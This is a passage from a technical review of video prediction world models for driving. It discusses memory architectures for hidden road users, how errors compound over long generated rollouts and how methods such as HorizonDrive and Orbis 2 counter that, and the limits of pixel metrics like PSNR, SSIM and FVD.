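GAIA-1, which Wayve presented in 2023, is the closest of the four to a language model. It represents each frame as 576 tokens and predicts them one at a time, also taking text and driving actions as input. Its window holds 26 frames at 6.25 frames a second, or about four seconds. A separate diffusion decoder turns the tokens into video.

Vista (2024) uses diffusion to generate a whole clip at once, 25 frames at 10 frames a second. To make a longer video, it starts a new clip from the last three frames of the previous one. Its designers chose three because that is enough to estimate position, speed and acceleration, but three frames span only 0.2 seconds. A cyclist who goes out of sight a second before a clip ends does not appear in the frames used to start the next one.

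DrivingWorld (2024) also predicts tokens, but in two stages. It first predicts a state for the whole next frame from the past frames, then fills in that frame's tokens. This keeps the frame consistent with the motion before it and avoids treating the video as one long string of tokens. Some tokens are masked during training to make the model less prone to drift.

Epona (2025) uses a transformer to summarise the recent frames and the car's path, then uses diffusion to generate the next frame and a planned path from that summary. It recomputes the summary from a window of recent history at every step instead of carrying it forward, so the summary only slightly resembles a recurrent state. *Drive-JEPA* describes Epona as a hybrid of diffusion and autoregression that remains computationally heavy because it reconstructs pixels.

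All four models can generate video much longer than their windows, and DrivingWorld and Epona were designed for long rollouts. The length of a rollout therefore doesn't measure memory, because a model can generate a minute of convincing street video while using only the last few seconds as input.

### State-space models

State-space models bring back the recurrent state in a form that is easier to train. The basic version updates a state hₜ with a linear equation:

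hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ,  yₜ = C·hₜ

The input xₜ is the current frame or token, and yₜ is what the layer passes on. The matrices A, B and C are learned. Unlike a ConvLSTM, the update has no tanh and no gate that depends on the previous state, so one can write the state directly as a sum over the past:

hₜ = B·xₜ + A·B·xₜ₋₁ + A²·B·xₜ₋₂ + …

A computer can evaluate this sum for all frames in parallel during training, whereas an LSTM must process them in order. When making predictions, the model needs only the last state, so the amount of computation per frame stays constant.

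The powers of A determine how long information stays in the state. If an entry of the state is multiplied by 0.99 at each frame, 0.2% of it remains after a minute at 10 frames a second. With a factor of 0.999, 55% remains. If A is fixed, information decays at the same rate whether it came from a frame showing an empty road or a child running behind a van. Mamba, a widely used variant, computes A and B from the current input, so the network can learn to keep some inputs longer than others. This does much of what an LSTM's gates do while keeping the update linear in the state.

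Po and colleagues (2025) built a video model that combines state-space layers with attention over nearby frames. They reported better long-range memory than earlier designs in a maze and in the game Minecraft. Little changes in either world while the player looks away, so a street is a harder test because its road users keep moving.

In driving, state-space models have mostly served other purposes. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists recent uses in path forecasting, in building bird's-eye views, and in complete driving networks. The paper's planner, StableDrive, applies Mamba to a sequence of just two items, the previous plan and the current one. This controls how much the previous plan counts, but it provides little evidence about whether a state-space model could remember a street for a minute.

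*Inertial Video World Models* (2026) returns to a recurrent state more directly. The model receives a single real frame and generates every later frame from its own state and the planned actions. At each step, it moves the stored content according to the predicted motion before updating it. The memory therefore moves with the picture, which a ConvLSTM does not guarantee. Because the state starts from one frame, it cannot include anyone who was out of sight in that frame.

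A recurrent model must also be trained over long stretches to learn to keep information in its state for long. *PokéWorld* (Hwang, Shin and Park, 2026) studied this over hours of play in the game Pokémon Emerald, where an early choice determines what should appear much later. Models with standard training failed to reflect the earlier choice. The paper's training method starts with short clips, then carries the model's state through whole playthroughs. In the last stage, the model continues from its own frames after two histories that require different outcomes, so it can do well only by using the past. Driving recordings could supply similar pairs, though a car doesn't need hours of memory.

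### The pedestrian behind the van

Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting in a queue when a pedestrian walks behind a parked van and stays out of sight for six seconds. By the end of those six seconds, every frame in the predictor's four-second input window shows the van but no pedestrian.

Now suppose that nobody ever walked behind the van, but the last four seconds of video look the same. The predictor receives identical input in both cases, so it must give the same forecast, or the same distribution of forecasts. It may have learned that people sometimes emerge from behind vans, and show this in a small share of its samples, but it cannot raise that share when someone is actually there. More training data or a larger model would not change this while the window stays at four seconds.

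A recurrent state could distinguish the two cases, but only if it stores more than the last image of the pedestrian. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m a second, someone passes a six-metre van in just over four seconds. If nobody has come out after six seconds, the pedestrian has probably stopped or changed direction, and may be about to step into the road in front of the van. Zidan and colleagues describe the state of a world model as "belief-like" when part of the world is out of sight, meaning that the model has to infer it from the history. Here the belief should cover several possible positions for the pedestrian, and shift between them as time passes without a sighting.

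Ordinary training does little to teach a network to remember a hidden pedestrian. The memory doesn't improve next-frame predictions until the pedestrian reappears, and then it helps in only a few frames, over perhaps 0.1% of the pixels.

Several recent benchmarks test this kind of memory in general video models. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) introduced StEvo-Bench, in which the camera turns away from a process such as water pouring or ice melting, or the view of it is blocked. When the process comes back into view, the benchmark checks whether it has continued, whether the result is physically plausible, and whether the rest of the scene has stayed the same. The models had trouble separating what happens in the world from what the camera can see.

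WRBench also moves the camera away and back. In results for 23 model entries, *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change* found a correlation of 0.97 between two measures of consistency while the scene is visible, and 0.94 between two measures taken after the camera returned. But the first pair was only loosely related to the second, so a model that keeps a visible street consistent may still get a hidden part of it wrong. Giving a model more of the scene it had already seen mostly helped it to look back, but did not help it to get the hidden outcome right. In the van example, stored frames from six seconds ago would show the pedestrian approaching the van, but the model would still have to work out where the pedestrian is now.

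*World Observer* (2026) points out that both benchmarks rely on a vision-language model to rate whether a hidden object's reappearance looks natural. Neither measures where the object should have been, and a pedestrian who reappears at the wrong end of a van can still look natural. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (Ma, 2026) avoids this problem by using 360-degree video. Each tested model receives an ordinary view, while the full recording shows what happened outside it. The models stayed consistent for a short time, then got much worse once objects had left the view.

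This result matters less for a car, because a vehicle with cameras on all sides can keep filming a cyclist who leaves the front view. It needs memory mainly for people hidden behind other objects, whom none of its cameras can film. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tests a situation closer to this. In clips with a coin composited onto real hands, one released video encoder lost the coin once the hand closed. However, the clips held out for testing contain only 8 and 4 such events, and the paper's main finding rests on synthetic scenes. The paper also leaves out diffusion models and models with a built-in memory, the two kinds that matter most for choosing between a window and a state.

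Several methods can give a video model this kind of memory, and *World Observer* criticises each one. A generative model may continue the unseen part plausibly but wrongly. A store of old frames contains only what the camera recorded. An explicit list of objects, whose positions the system projects forward in time, requires other software to identify each object. Driving systems often have such software already, since path forecasting depends on it. A tracker can keep the pedestrian on its list after they disappear from view and pass a likely position to the video predictor as an extra input. This seems the most practical option for a car today, although it doesn't help with hidden objects that the tracker never recognised.

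### More history can make a planner worse

Experiments by Liu and colleagues with StableDrive suggest that a driving system should not always use as much history as it can, at least when that history is its own earlier plans. The planner makes a new plan every half-second and also uses earlier plans as input. They compared versions that used one, two or four earlier plans on nuScenes, averaging the results over horizons of one to six seconds.

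| Earlier plans | Distance from the driver's path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 m | 0.66% |
| 2 | 1.27 m | 0.83% |
| 4 | 1.24 m | 0.87% |

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the age of the information. An earlier plan is a prediction, with its own errors and assumptions about speed. If the car was accelerating a second ago and now has to brake, the old plan may still have the right shape but the wrong speed.

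The design of the memory matters as well. MomAD, an earlier planner, uses attention to combine its previous candidate plans. Attention weights add up to 1, so MomAD can favour one old plan over another but cannot directly ignore them all. StableDrive's Mamba unit can reduce the influence of the past as a whole. When Liu and colleagues added only this unit, the average collision rate fell from about 0.85%, in their own reproduction of MomAD, to 0.70%, while the average distance from the driver's path rose slightly, from 1.26 to 1.31 m. The rest of the improvement came from training with extra targets for speed and braking, then averaging the weights of the two trained versions.

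The differences are small. The validation set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds, or about 6,000 plans, so 0.2 percentage points is about a dozen plans. The test also compared plans with recordings and never let the planner drive. More importantly, a plan from two seconds ago may be obsolete, while a video frame from two seconds ago is still an accurate record of where the pedestrian was. The result is therefore better evidence against feeding a system its own past predictions without a way to discount them than against remembering past video. The same thing happens in every long rollout, as the window fills with the model's own predictions.

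Even with real frames, a network has to learn to use the extra history, and the non-recurrent network of Villegas and colleagues failed to do so.

### Making the latents easier to predict

Another line of work changes what the model has to predict. Most video models use an autoencoder trained only to reproduce images, so its latents contain everything visible, predictable or not, including the movement of leaves and the grain of the asphalt.

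Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, use artificial data to demonstrate the problem. Each observation has 102 numbers, of which two change predictably with the action and 100 are fresh noise at every step. An encoder trained to reproduce the observation uses most of its capacity on the noise, and its latents are as hard to predict as the raw data. An encoder trained only for predictability keeps the two useful numbers and loses nearly everything else. An encoder trained for both reproduces the observation almost as well as the first, and the error in predicting its latents is almost 50 times smaller.

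They then applied the same idea to video of robot arms, using the loss

L = (1 − λ)·L_reconstruction + λ·L_temporal

The temporal term rewards latents from which a small auxiliary network can, for example, predict the next latent given the action. The weight λ controls how much this term counts. Training the network to predict future pixels instead barely helped, which fits the view that pixel detail causes the difficulty.

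Scardecchia and Yang also give the decoder a past frame when it reconstructs a new one, so the latent does not need to repeat details already in that frame. With both changes, video models trained more than seven times faster and needed as little as a fifth of the diffusion steps for the same quality. Errors over long horizons and in unfamiliar conditions fell by 15–24%.

*Denoising Predictive Coding* (Kwak, 2026) trains the latents and the predictor together with a single loss, the error in recovering future latents from noise given the past ones. Scardecchia and Yang instead fix the latents before they train the video model. Kwak's method uses prediction error as the training signal for the representation, unlike PredNet, which the name recalls and which passes its errors up through the network at every frame.

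Kwak's method did better on real driving and navigation than both a frozen representation and a version that makes a single deterministic prediction. The second comparison is especially interesting for driving because Villegas and colleagues had found no clear benefit on KITTI from modelling several futures.

Scardecchia and Yang's gains are less certain to carry over to a car, because their decoder keeps using the first frame as its past frame throughout a rollout. That frame stays useful for a robot arm, which usually works in front of a static background, but a moving car passes most of what the frame showed within a few seconds.

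## How are many future frames generated, and why do errors grow?

A six-second forecast at 10 frames a second contains 60 frames. Most driving predictors generate frames one at a time or in short blocks and use each result as input for the next, so an error in an early frame can affect every later one. Recent systems can keep generated video looking realistic for minutes, though the traffic in it may still be wrong.

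### The rollout procedure

A rollout of single frames works as follows:

1. The predictor reads the last real frames. A windowed model keeps them as its context, while a recurrent network uses them to build up its state.
2. If the model takes actions, the system supplies the action for the coming interval.
3. The model predicts the next frame. A model with a random input first draws new random numbers.
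4. The predicted frame enters the window and the oldest frame leaves. A recurrent network instead updates its state from the predicted frame.
5. The system returns to step 2 until it reaches the horizon.

Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Orbis*, generate driving video this way, one frame per step. Other models generate K frames at once from a window of T frames and the planned controls c:

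x̂ₜ₊₁, …, x̂ₜ₊ₖ ~ p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₖ | xₜ₋ₜ₊₁…xₜ in the window, cₜ₊₁, …, cₜ₊ₖ)

The window then moves forward by K frames. *HorizonDrive* (2026), a driving simulator from several universities and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, uses a window of 11 frames and blocks of 10. After two blocks, the window contains no real frames.

Generating frames in blocks of 10 reduces the number of times the system takes its own output as input, from 60 to 6 in a six-second forecast. But the system needs the actions for the whole block in advance, so driving software under test cannot react to the generated video for a full second.

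The actions can come from a recording, from a path that a planner is evaluating, or from driving software that processes the latest generated frames. Without actions, the model also has to predict what the driver will do. Its rollout may then turn left where the real driver turned right, which is not necessarily a mistake.

### Training on real frames, running on generated ones

Developers usually train a predictor with teacher forcing, which means that at every training step the network receives the frames the camera recorded instead of its own earlier predictions. This is simple and efficient because developers do not have to run rollouts during training.

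In a rollout, the network has to predict from its own frames instead of the real ones it saw in training. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described it for networks that generate text, where an early wrong word can put the rest of the sentence in a context that never occurred in training. A slightly blurred street is such a context for a video network that has only learned to continue sharp frames, so its next frame may be worse, and the one after that worse still.

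PredNet and PreCNet have an additional problem in a rollout, because both correct their memory using the difference between the forecast and the frame that arrives. A rollout feeds the forecast back in as the next frame, so, as *PreCNet* notes, the difference is always zero. During training, a zero meant that the forecast was perfect, but in a rollout the difference is zero even when the forecast is wrong, because there is no real frame to compare it with.

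### How fast errors can grow

A short calculation gives an upper limit on the error. Let dₙ be the distance between the predicted and the true frame after n steps, and make two assumptions:

- Starting from a correct input, one step adds an error of at most e.
- If two inputs differ by d, the model's outputs for them differ by at most L·d.

The first real frame is correct, so d₀ = 0. At each later step, the model multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most e:

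dₙ₊₁ ≤ L·dₙ + e

Applying this repeatedly gives d₁ ≤ e, d₂ ≤ e + L·e, and in general

dₙ ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = e(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L = 1, the sum is n·e. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives this derivation for models that predict latents. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the idea to models that predict probabilities, for a fixed sequence of actions.

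| Steps | Time at 10 frames a second | L = 0.95 | L = 1 | L = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 s | 8e | 10e | 13e |
| 60 | 6 s | 19e | 60e | 354e |
| 200 | 20 s | 20e | 200e | 346,000e |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds e/(1 − L), which is 20e for L = 0.95. When L is above 1, the upper bound on the total error grows exponentially with the number of predicted frames. A small change in L therefore matters far more over 20 seconds than over one.

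The actual error can be smaller than the bound because errors in different directions can partly cancel. Calculating the bound also requires a value for L, which is hard to establish for a large video model. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, found no worst-case analysis of this kind among the works it covered.

The assumption that e stays constant is a more serious weakness. Teacher forcing makes e small for real histories, but the bound holds only if e is also small for generated ones. If the generated frames deteriorate enough that the model makes larger new errors at each step, the total error can keep growing even with L = 0.95. The calculation also assumes a single true future and treats errors of the same size alike, whether they affect a pedestrian or the sky.

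Taking fewer, longer steps can limit error accumulation. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) predicts a distant state directly from the current one and the planned actions, so it doesn't feed intermediate errors back in as input. This lowers the error bound if the single long step has a smaller error than the short steps could accumulate in total. For L = 1.05, replacing tenth-of-a-second steps with half-second steps lowers the bound as long as the error of each long step is below 5.5e. However, the method produces no frames in between and needs all the actions in advance.

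Measured errors have grown more slowly than the worst cases in the table. After Lotter and colleagues trained PredNet on rollouts, its mean squared error rose roughly linearly from the second predicted frame to the tenth. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, so it grew more slowly than the limit for L = 1. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a driving system learns partly inside a latent model, and the error in predicting the reward for good driving rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth. The model received the actions the car actually took, so a difference in actions cannot explain the 4.3-fold increase. But these rollouts cover only 5 to 10 steps, too few to show whether growth stays this slow over a minute.

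### What drift looks like in driving video

*LongForcing* (2026) lists several errors: shifts in position or colour, growing blur and noise, and motion that no longer matches the actions. Colour shifts can grow from a tiny bias. If each frame were 0.2% brighter than the last, the picture would be almost 50% brighter after 200 frames. Blur also accumulates, because a model that softens each frame a little starts the next step with less detail.

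HorizonDrive compared rollouts of different clips and found that early errors were similar across clips, while later errors were larger and specific to each clip. A general correction for colour or sharpness could therefore help in early frames, but would probably not fix later frames in which the layout of the street has changed.

Road users can change identity, vanish or appear. The failure criteria in *What-If World* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, include a taxi that turns into a bus, lane markings that change in number, and junctions that appear mid-video. In one of its examples, new lanes appear where there was grass. Missing vehicles are also common, which Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *BoschDreams-7V*, attribute to making one network work out both the traffic and the pixels. Two cars can also merge if they overlap in a blurred frame, because once the sharp frames have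 left the input window, nothing in it shows that there were two.

Turns are especially difficult because the model has to generate the street that comes into view. Mousakhan and colleagues found that earlier models did well on straight roads but their frames often blurred in turns. The simulated car then tended to stop too early or leave the natural path of the turn. With Vista, for example, it stopped within 10 seconds. The researchers attribute this to the model's inability to recover from its own degraded frames. Bends may also straighten out, because a blurred bend gives little evidence of curvature and most recorded driving is fairly straight. The models also made the car jitter or slide sideways, which real cars don't do in ordinary driving.

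### Training a predictor on its own output

The most direct remedy is to include generated frames in training. Lotter and colleagues fine-tuned the trained PredNet on 15-frame clips. The network received real frames for the first 10 steps and its own predictions for the last 5, and the loss compared all of its predictions with the recorded frames.

The original PredNet broke down when it had to use its own predicted frames as input. The retrained version could extrapolate the shape of an approaching shadow and the path of a car moving to the right. It still did better than copying the last frame beyond the five steps it had trained on, but its predictions became blurry, as one would expect from a network that predicts a single future.

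Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, a gradual version in which training starts with only real inputs and replaces more and more of them with the network's own output. It improved results on several text and sequence tasks, and they used it in their winning entry in a 2015 image-captioning contest.

Both methods are meant to reduce drift, but for video they can reward the sudden changes that make a rollout implausible, because the target is still the recorded frame even after the prediction has diverged from the recording. If a predicted frame shows a cyclist one metre too far to the left, the network learns to move the cyclist back by a metre in a tenth of a second. If the network plausibly predicts that a pedestrian steps into the road, but the real pedestrian waited, it learns to make the pedestrian vanish.

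A developer can also run the model for several steps and add up the losses, so that training accounts for how early errors affect later frames. The rollout loss that Zhu and colleagues added to their planner works this way. However, the computer has to run the steps in order and normally keep all their intermediate results in memory. *LongForcing* adds that a loss over a short rollout does not capture failures that first occur later. For example, training on five-second rollouts gives no signal to correct a colour shift that starts after eight seconds.

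Adding random noise to the context frames takes less computation because it needs no rollout. In Orbis, training removes the context half of the time and adds noise to it in half of the remaining cases. A related method, diffusion forcing, gives every frame its own random noise level, and the network learns to restore them all. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) lists diffusion forcing among several ways of reducing exposure bias.

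Random noise only roughly approximates the model's own mistakes. *LongForcing* found that the average values of the latents shifted in a consistent direction late in a rollout, whereas random noise has no preferred direction. Noise also doesn't reproduce errors such as a missing car or an extra lane. A model trained with added noise may therefore handle grainy frames well but fail to correct a street it has predicted wrongly.

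### Long forecasts against the next frame

PreCNet shows that a model can predict the next frame well but later frames poorly. It was trained to predict only one frame ahead, then tested by feeding its predictions back in as input for 1.5 seconds of Caltech Pedestrian video. The table gives the structural similarity between the predicted and real frames. RC-GAN is a network trained to predict both forwards and backwards in time.

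| Network | 1 frame | 3 frames | 6 frames | 9 frames | 15 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredNet | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| RC-GAN | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| PreCNet, trained on KITTI | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| PreCNet, trained on BDD100K | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.56 |

When trained on the same KITTI data, PreCNet predicts the first frame most accurately but falls behind RC-GAN by the third frame and behind PredNet by the fifteenth. The PreCNet paper suggests that when a network feeds back its own predictions, improving its long forecasts may worsen its next-frame predictions, and vice versa. These results alone cannot establish that trade-off, because the three models differ in many ways.

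*Recurrent Environment Simulators* (2017) had already tested the idea more directly by varying how often a video game simulator trained on its own predictions. Longer runs of predicted inputs improved long-term accuracy but made short-term forecasts less accurate, usually because they were blurrier. Alternating between real and predicted inputs helped less than using the same share of predicted inputs in one run, because a network trained on alternating inputs never had to predict more than two steps ahead.

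The trade-off therefore seems to hold for a given network and dataset, but it isn't fixed, since training PreCNet on more video improved its forecasts at every horizon in the table.

### HorizonDrive: learning to recover

HorizonDrive trains a model to repair the results of its own rollouts, then uses it to teach a faster one. The first stage, called scheduled rollout recovery, has four steps:

1. The developers train an ordinary model on real history.
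2. They let it generate a long rollout, in which errors accumulate.
3. They take a stretch of generated frames as the history and the real frames that followed as the target.
4. They train the model to predict the real frames from the damaged history.

Training starts with histories from late in the rollout, where errors are severe, then moves to earlier histories with milder errors. At first, the history switches abruptly from generated to real frames. Later, the developers blend the two around the boundary so the model learns to make finer corrections.

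This method also uses the recorded future as its target, so it could train the model to make objects jump or vanish. HorizonDrive reduces that risk by giving the model a map and boxes marking road users for the future frames. The model receives the cyclist's correct position as an input, so it does not have to infer it from the damaged history.

In the second stage, the repaired model acts as a teacher for a student model. The teacher generates 40 frames per block in many denoising steps, while the student generates 10 frames per block in four steps. One diffusion network estimates how to make a noisy clip more like the teacher's output, and another estimates how to make it more like the student's. The difference between these estimates gives the direction for training, so the student does not have to copy any particular video. The student is trained on rollouts of 20 blocks.

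On nuScenes, the finished model generated 200 new frames after 11 real ones, about 20 seconds in total, and reached an FVD of 93.0 (lower is better). Three other methods for preventing drift, retrained with the same base model, data and controls, scored between 148 and 161. A test of the two stages shows where the improvement came from:

| Which model had recovery training | FVD |
|---|---|
| Neither | 141.9 |
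| Student only | 128.8 |
| Teacher only | 107.5 |
| Both | 93.0 |

The teacher matters more, which makes sense because a student cannot learn stable rollouts from a teacher that drifts. The length of the practice rollouts also mattered. Increasing it from 1 block to 4 did not improve video quality (FVD was 135 and 139, where lower is better), but 20 blocks reduced FVD to 93.

*HorizonDrive* also tracks image quality block by block. Its own model's quality stays stable over 19 blocks, while the quality of Self-Forcing++, one of the retrained rivals, declines steadily. The paper shows rollouts of about a minute only as examples, without scores. It describes the student as real-time, but on one Nvidia 5090 graphics card the student is too slow for video at 10 frames a second. Generating 10 frames takes 1.8 seconds at 256 by 512 pixels and 5.8 seconds at 384 by 768.

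### Orbis 2: predicting at two time scales

*Orbis 2* (Mittal, Mousakhan and colleagues, 2026) divides the forecast between two networks. The upper network predicts a compact description of the scene half a second ahead from five earlier descriptions spaced half a second apart. The lower network uses this prediction and the last five detailed frames to generate the next five frames, at 10 frames a second. The upper network therefore takes only 12 steps to forecast six seconds.

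The upper network's latents leave out most fine texture and match the features of DINOv2, an image network whose features separate objects and surfaces well. The lower network's latents keep the detail needed to draw the picture.

To measure drift, Mittal and colleagues divide a 16-second rollout into four segments, calculate the FVD of each, and compute

FVD slope = (FVD₄ − FVD₁)/3

The slope is the average worsening per segment. The table gives results for clips of turns from the nuPlan driving dataset. Cosmos 2.5 is a general video model from Nvidia.

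| Model | FVD over 6 s | FVD slope | Rise from first to last segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 353 | 435 | 1,304 |
| GEM | 319 | 258 | 774 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 126 | 189 | 568 |
| Orbis | 239 | 100 | 299 |
| Epona | 124 | 94 | 282 |
| Orbis 2 | 188 | 46 | 139 |

Cosmos and Epona produce better video than Orbis 2 over six seconds, but their video worsens faster, so the models' ranking would depend on the length of the rollout. Epona's scores probably benefit from its training on nuPlan, as it does much worse on Waymo's data. Small differences in score deserve little weight, because the same group measured Vista at 414 on the turning clips a year earlier and at 353 here.

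Smaller versions of Orbis 2 help explain its stability. Their scores also come from the turning clips, but the FVD covers all 16 seconds.

| Design | FVD | FVD slope | Visible behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, detailed latents | 170 | 102 | Drifts |
| One network, abstract latents | 490 | 48 | Stable but lacks detail |
| Two networks, upper one abstract at 2 frames a second | 209 | 48 | Stable and detailed |
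| Two networks, upper one detailed at 2 frames a second | 208 | 81 | Drifts |
| Two networks, upper one abstract at 10 frames a second | 551 | 137 | Gradually stops moving |

The abstract latents seem to provide most of the stability, because a single network that uses them has almost the same slope as the full design. The second network restores the detail. Time scale also matters. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the upper network loses the motion when it predicts every tenth of a second, because abstract latents are too coarse to register such small movements. The full design still has a worse overall FVD than the single detailed network, so it gains stability but loses some picture quality.

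Training mattered as much as the architecture. With teacher forcing alone, the two-network design had a slope of 107, no better than the single detailed network. Training the upper network with diffusion forcing and then teacher forcing reduced the slope to 48. Exposure bias cannot fully explain this, because Mittal and colleagues also found that teacher forcing gives more stable rollouts than diffusion forcing. They think the diffusion-forcing stage helps by improving the network's internal features, but they did not test this explanation.

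They also report that models with more informative features drift less. Epona is an exception. It has the second-lowest slope, even though a simple readout of its features labels street scenes less accurately than for any other model in the comparison. Its familiarity with nuPlan may again be the reason. With only six models, the comparison is weak evidence of a link between informative features and lower drift.

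On an H100 data-centre GPU, Orbis 2 generates 4.4 frames a second at 512 by 288 pixels, compared with 0.7 for the first Orbis. A distilled version reaches 17.4, which is fast enough for video at 10 frames a second. Mittal and colleagues call its loss of performance marginal.

### Leaving the traffic to a simulator

Jiang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using a conventional simulator, instead of the network, to move the road users. In BoschDreams-7V, from the German supplier Bosch's Chinese operation, the simulator projects the road users' boxes and the road map into the views of seven cameras, and the network generates images that match this layout. The simulator still stores the position of a car that is hidden behind a van.

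Generated frames can still lose quality as the network feeds them back into its memory. Jiang and colleagues therefore train separate sets of weights for storing finished frames in memory and for denoising new ones, because the two tasks had required conflicting changes to shared weights. This and other changes in the last training stage reduced the FVD late in the rollout by 68%, to 119.5. A slower version that produces sharper frames reached 99.7.

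| System | Length of rollout | Frames per second | Information about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonDrive | About 20 s scored, about 1 minute shown | 5.6 or 1.7, by resolution | Map, boxes, car's motion, text |
| Orbis 2 | 16 s scored | 4.4, or 17.4 distilled | None, or the car's path |
| BoschDreams-7V | 209 s shown | 10.85 for each of seven cameras | Map, boxes, car's path, text |

The longest rollout is not necessarily the best forecast, because the three systems perform different tasks. Orbis 2 has to predict where the cars go without being given actions, whereas the other two receive this information at every step. The FVD scores are not comparable either, because the clips, cameras and time segments differ.

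### Is a stable rollout also a correct one?

A stable rollout can still be inaccurate. A model that always produced the same grey image would have L = 0, so its errors would never accumulate, but every frame would be wrong. The single abstract network in the Orbis 2 experiments is a milder case, with a low slope but a poor FVD throughout. The slope therefore needs to be reported with the quality of the first segment.

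A model could score well on both and still make errors that matter to a driver. Suppose a pedestrian vanishes from the generated video after two seconds, and the model then shows an empty street for the next 14 seconds, with sharp frames and correct colours. FVD may barely change, because many real streets are empty. The rollout is stable as video, but it fails as a forecast because it omits a pedestrian the car might have needed to brake for.

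Supplying the boxes prevents this error only if the simulator has the pedestrian in the right place. Supplying them also doesn't ensure that the video follows the car's path. In BoschDreams-7V, the path estimated from the video was on average 7.0 m from the reference path for the fast version and 4.9 m for the sharper version. Both errors are larger than the width of a traffic lane, although the pictures stay stable for minutes.

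A prediction can differ from the recording without being wrong, because more than one future may have been possible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore calls for errors that stay bounded, calibrated and compatible with the decisions a planner has to make, a stricter requirement than low error on the next frame.

How much drift a system can tolerate depends on its use. A planner in a moving car can discard its forecast and start again from real frames several times a second, so it needs only a few seconds of reliable prediction. A simulator has no real frames to return to once its car has left the recorded route. *From Generation to Simulation* points out that simulator developers advertise stability over 40 seconds or several minutes without an agreed test of stability. A useful test would fix the starting frames and the actions, then check at each second which road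 users are still present and where they are. Mittal and colleagues do part of this by testing whether Orbis 2 follows altered steering commands.

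## What do image and video quality scores measure?

Mean squared error, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare a predicted frame with the frame the camera recorded. FID and FVD compare a collection of generated images or clips with a collection of real ones. A forecast can score well on all six and still leave out a pedestrian, so recent benchmarks also check individual road users and the software that would use the video.

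### Comparing a frame with the recording

The mean squared error (MSE), the average of (x̂ − x)² over a frame, rewards the right brightness in the right place. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, where higher is better. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

On Caltech Pedestrian, PredNet's mean squared error of 0.00313 converts to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 25.0 dB. Copying the last frame gives an error of 0.00795, or 21.0 dB. Each halving of the error raises PSNR by about 3 dB.

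Papers that average PSNR frame by frame get a different figure from those that average the error first and then convert it to PSNR. Suppose a clip has two frames, an easy one with a mean squared error of 0.00026 and a hard one with 0.006. The average error is 0.00313, which converts to 25.0 dB. But the separate PSNRs are 35.9 and 22.2 dB, which average 29.0 dB. A car waiting at a red light records many easy frames, whose predictions are nearly perfect. Because PSNR is logarithmic, these frames raise the frame-by-frame average disproportionately, so it is never lower than the PSNR of the average error.

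Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images and averages the results:

SSIM = [(2μμ̂ + c₁)(2σₓₓ̂ + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ̂² + c₁)(σ² + σ̂² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ̂ are the mean brightness of the real and predicted windows, and σ² and σ̂² are their variances. Their covariance, σₓₓ̂, is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places in both windows. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 on this brightness scale, prevent division by zero.

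SSIM can distinguish errors that have the same MSE. For example, a window might have a mean brightness of 0.5 and a texture that varies by about 0.1 around it. A forecast that keeps the texture but is 0.1 too bright has an MSE of 0.01 and an SSIM of 0.98. A forecast that blurs the texture into flat grey also has an MSE of 0.01, but its SSIM is 0.08.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a trained image network computes from the two frames:

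LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Pₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ∘ (φₗₚ(x̂) − φₗₚ(x))‖²

φₗₚ is the normalised feature vector at position p of layer l, and Pₗ is the number of positions in that layer. The weights wₗ come from experiments in which people chose which of two altered image patches looked closer to an original. Lower is better. A tree with the right kind of foliage but slightly misplaced leaves costs little under LPIPS and a lot under MSE.

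*Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) points out that none of these measures captures consistency from one frame to the next. A video that is always 0.05 too bright has the same MSE as one that alternates between 0.05 too bright and 0.05 too dark, although the second flickers badly.

### A pedestrian who barely affects the score

Suppose a predictor gets a frame of 128 by 160 pixels right except that it erases a pedestrian 4 pixels wide and 10 pixels tall, who differs from the background by 0.3. In the original Caltech image this person would be nearly 40 pixels tall, and so about three seconds away at 55 km/h. The erased area is 40 of 20,480 pixels, and the added error is

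(40 / 20,480) × 0.3² = 0.00018

That is about 6% of PredNet's total error, or 0.24 dB. Making the whole picture too light by about 1.3% of full brightness would add the same amount of error, and few people would notice.

MSE can even be better when the predictor omits the pedestrian than when it draws them in slightly the wrong place. If the predictor draws the person sharply but 4 pixels too far to the left, the frame is wrong both where the person should be and where they were drawn. The penalty is 0.00035, twice the penalty for leaving the person out, although the misplaced pedestrian is much more useful to a planner.

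One remedy is to weight the error by object. Suppose half of the score comes from the pixels of labelled road users and half from everything else, and the forecast's error is normally 0.00313 in both. Erasing the only pedestrian then raises the score to 0.047, about 15 times its normal value. This weighting requires labels for the real frames, and it does little to penalize invented pedestrians, because they appear on pixels labelled as empty road.

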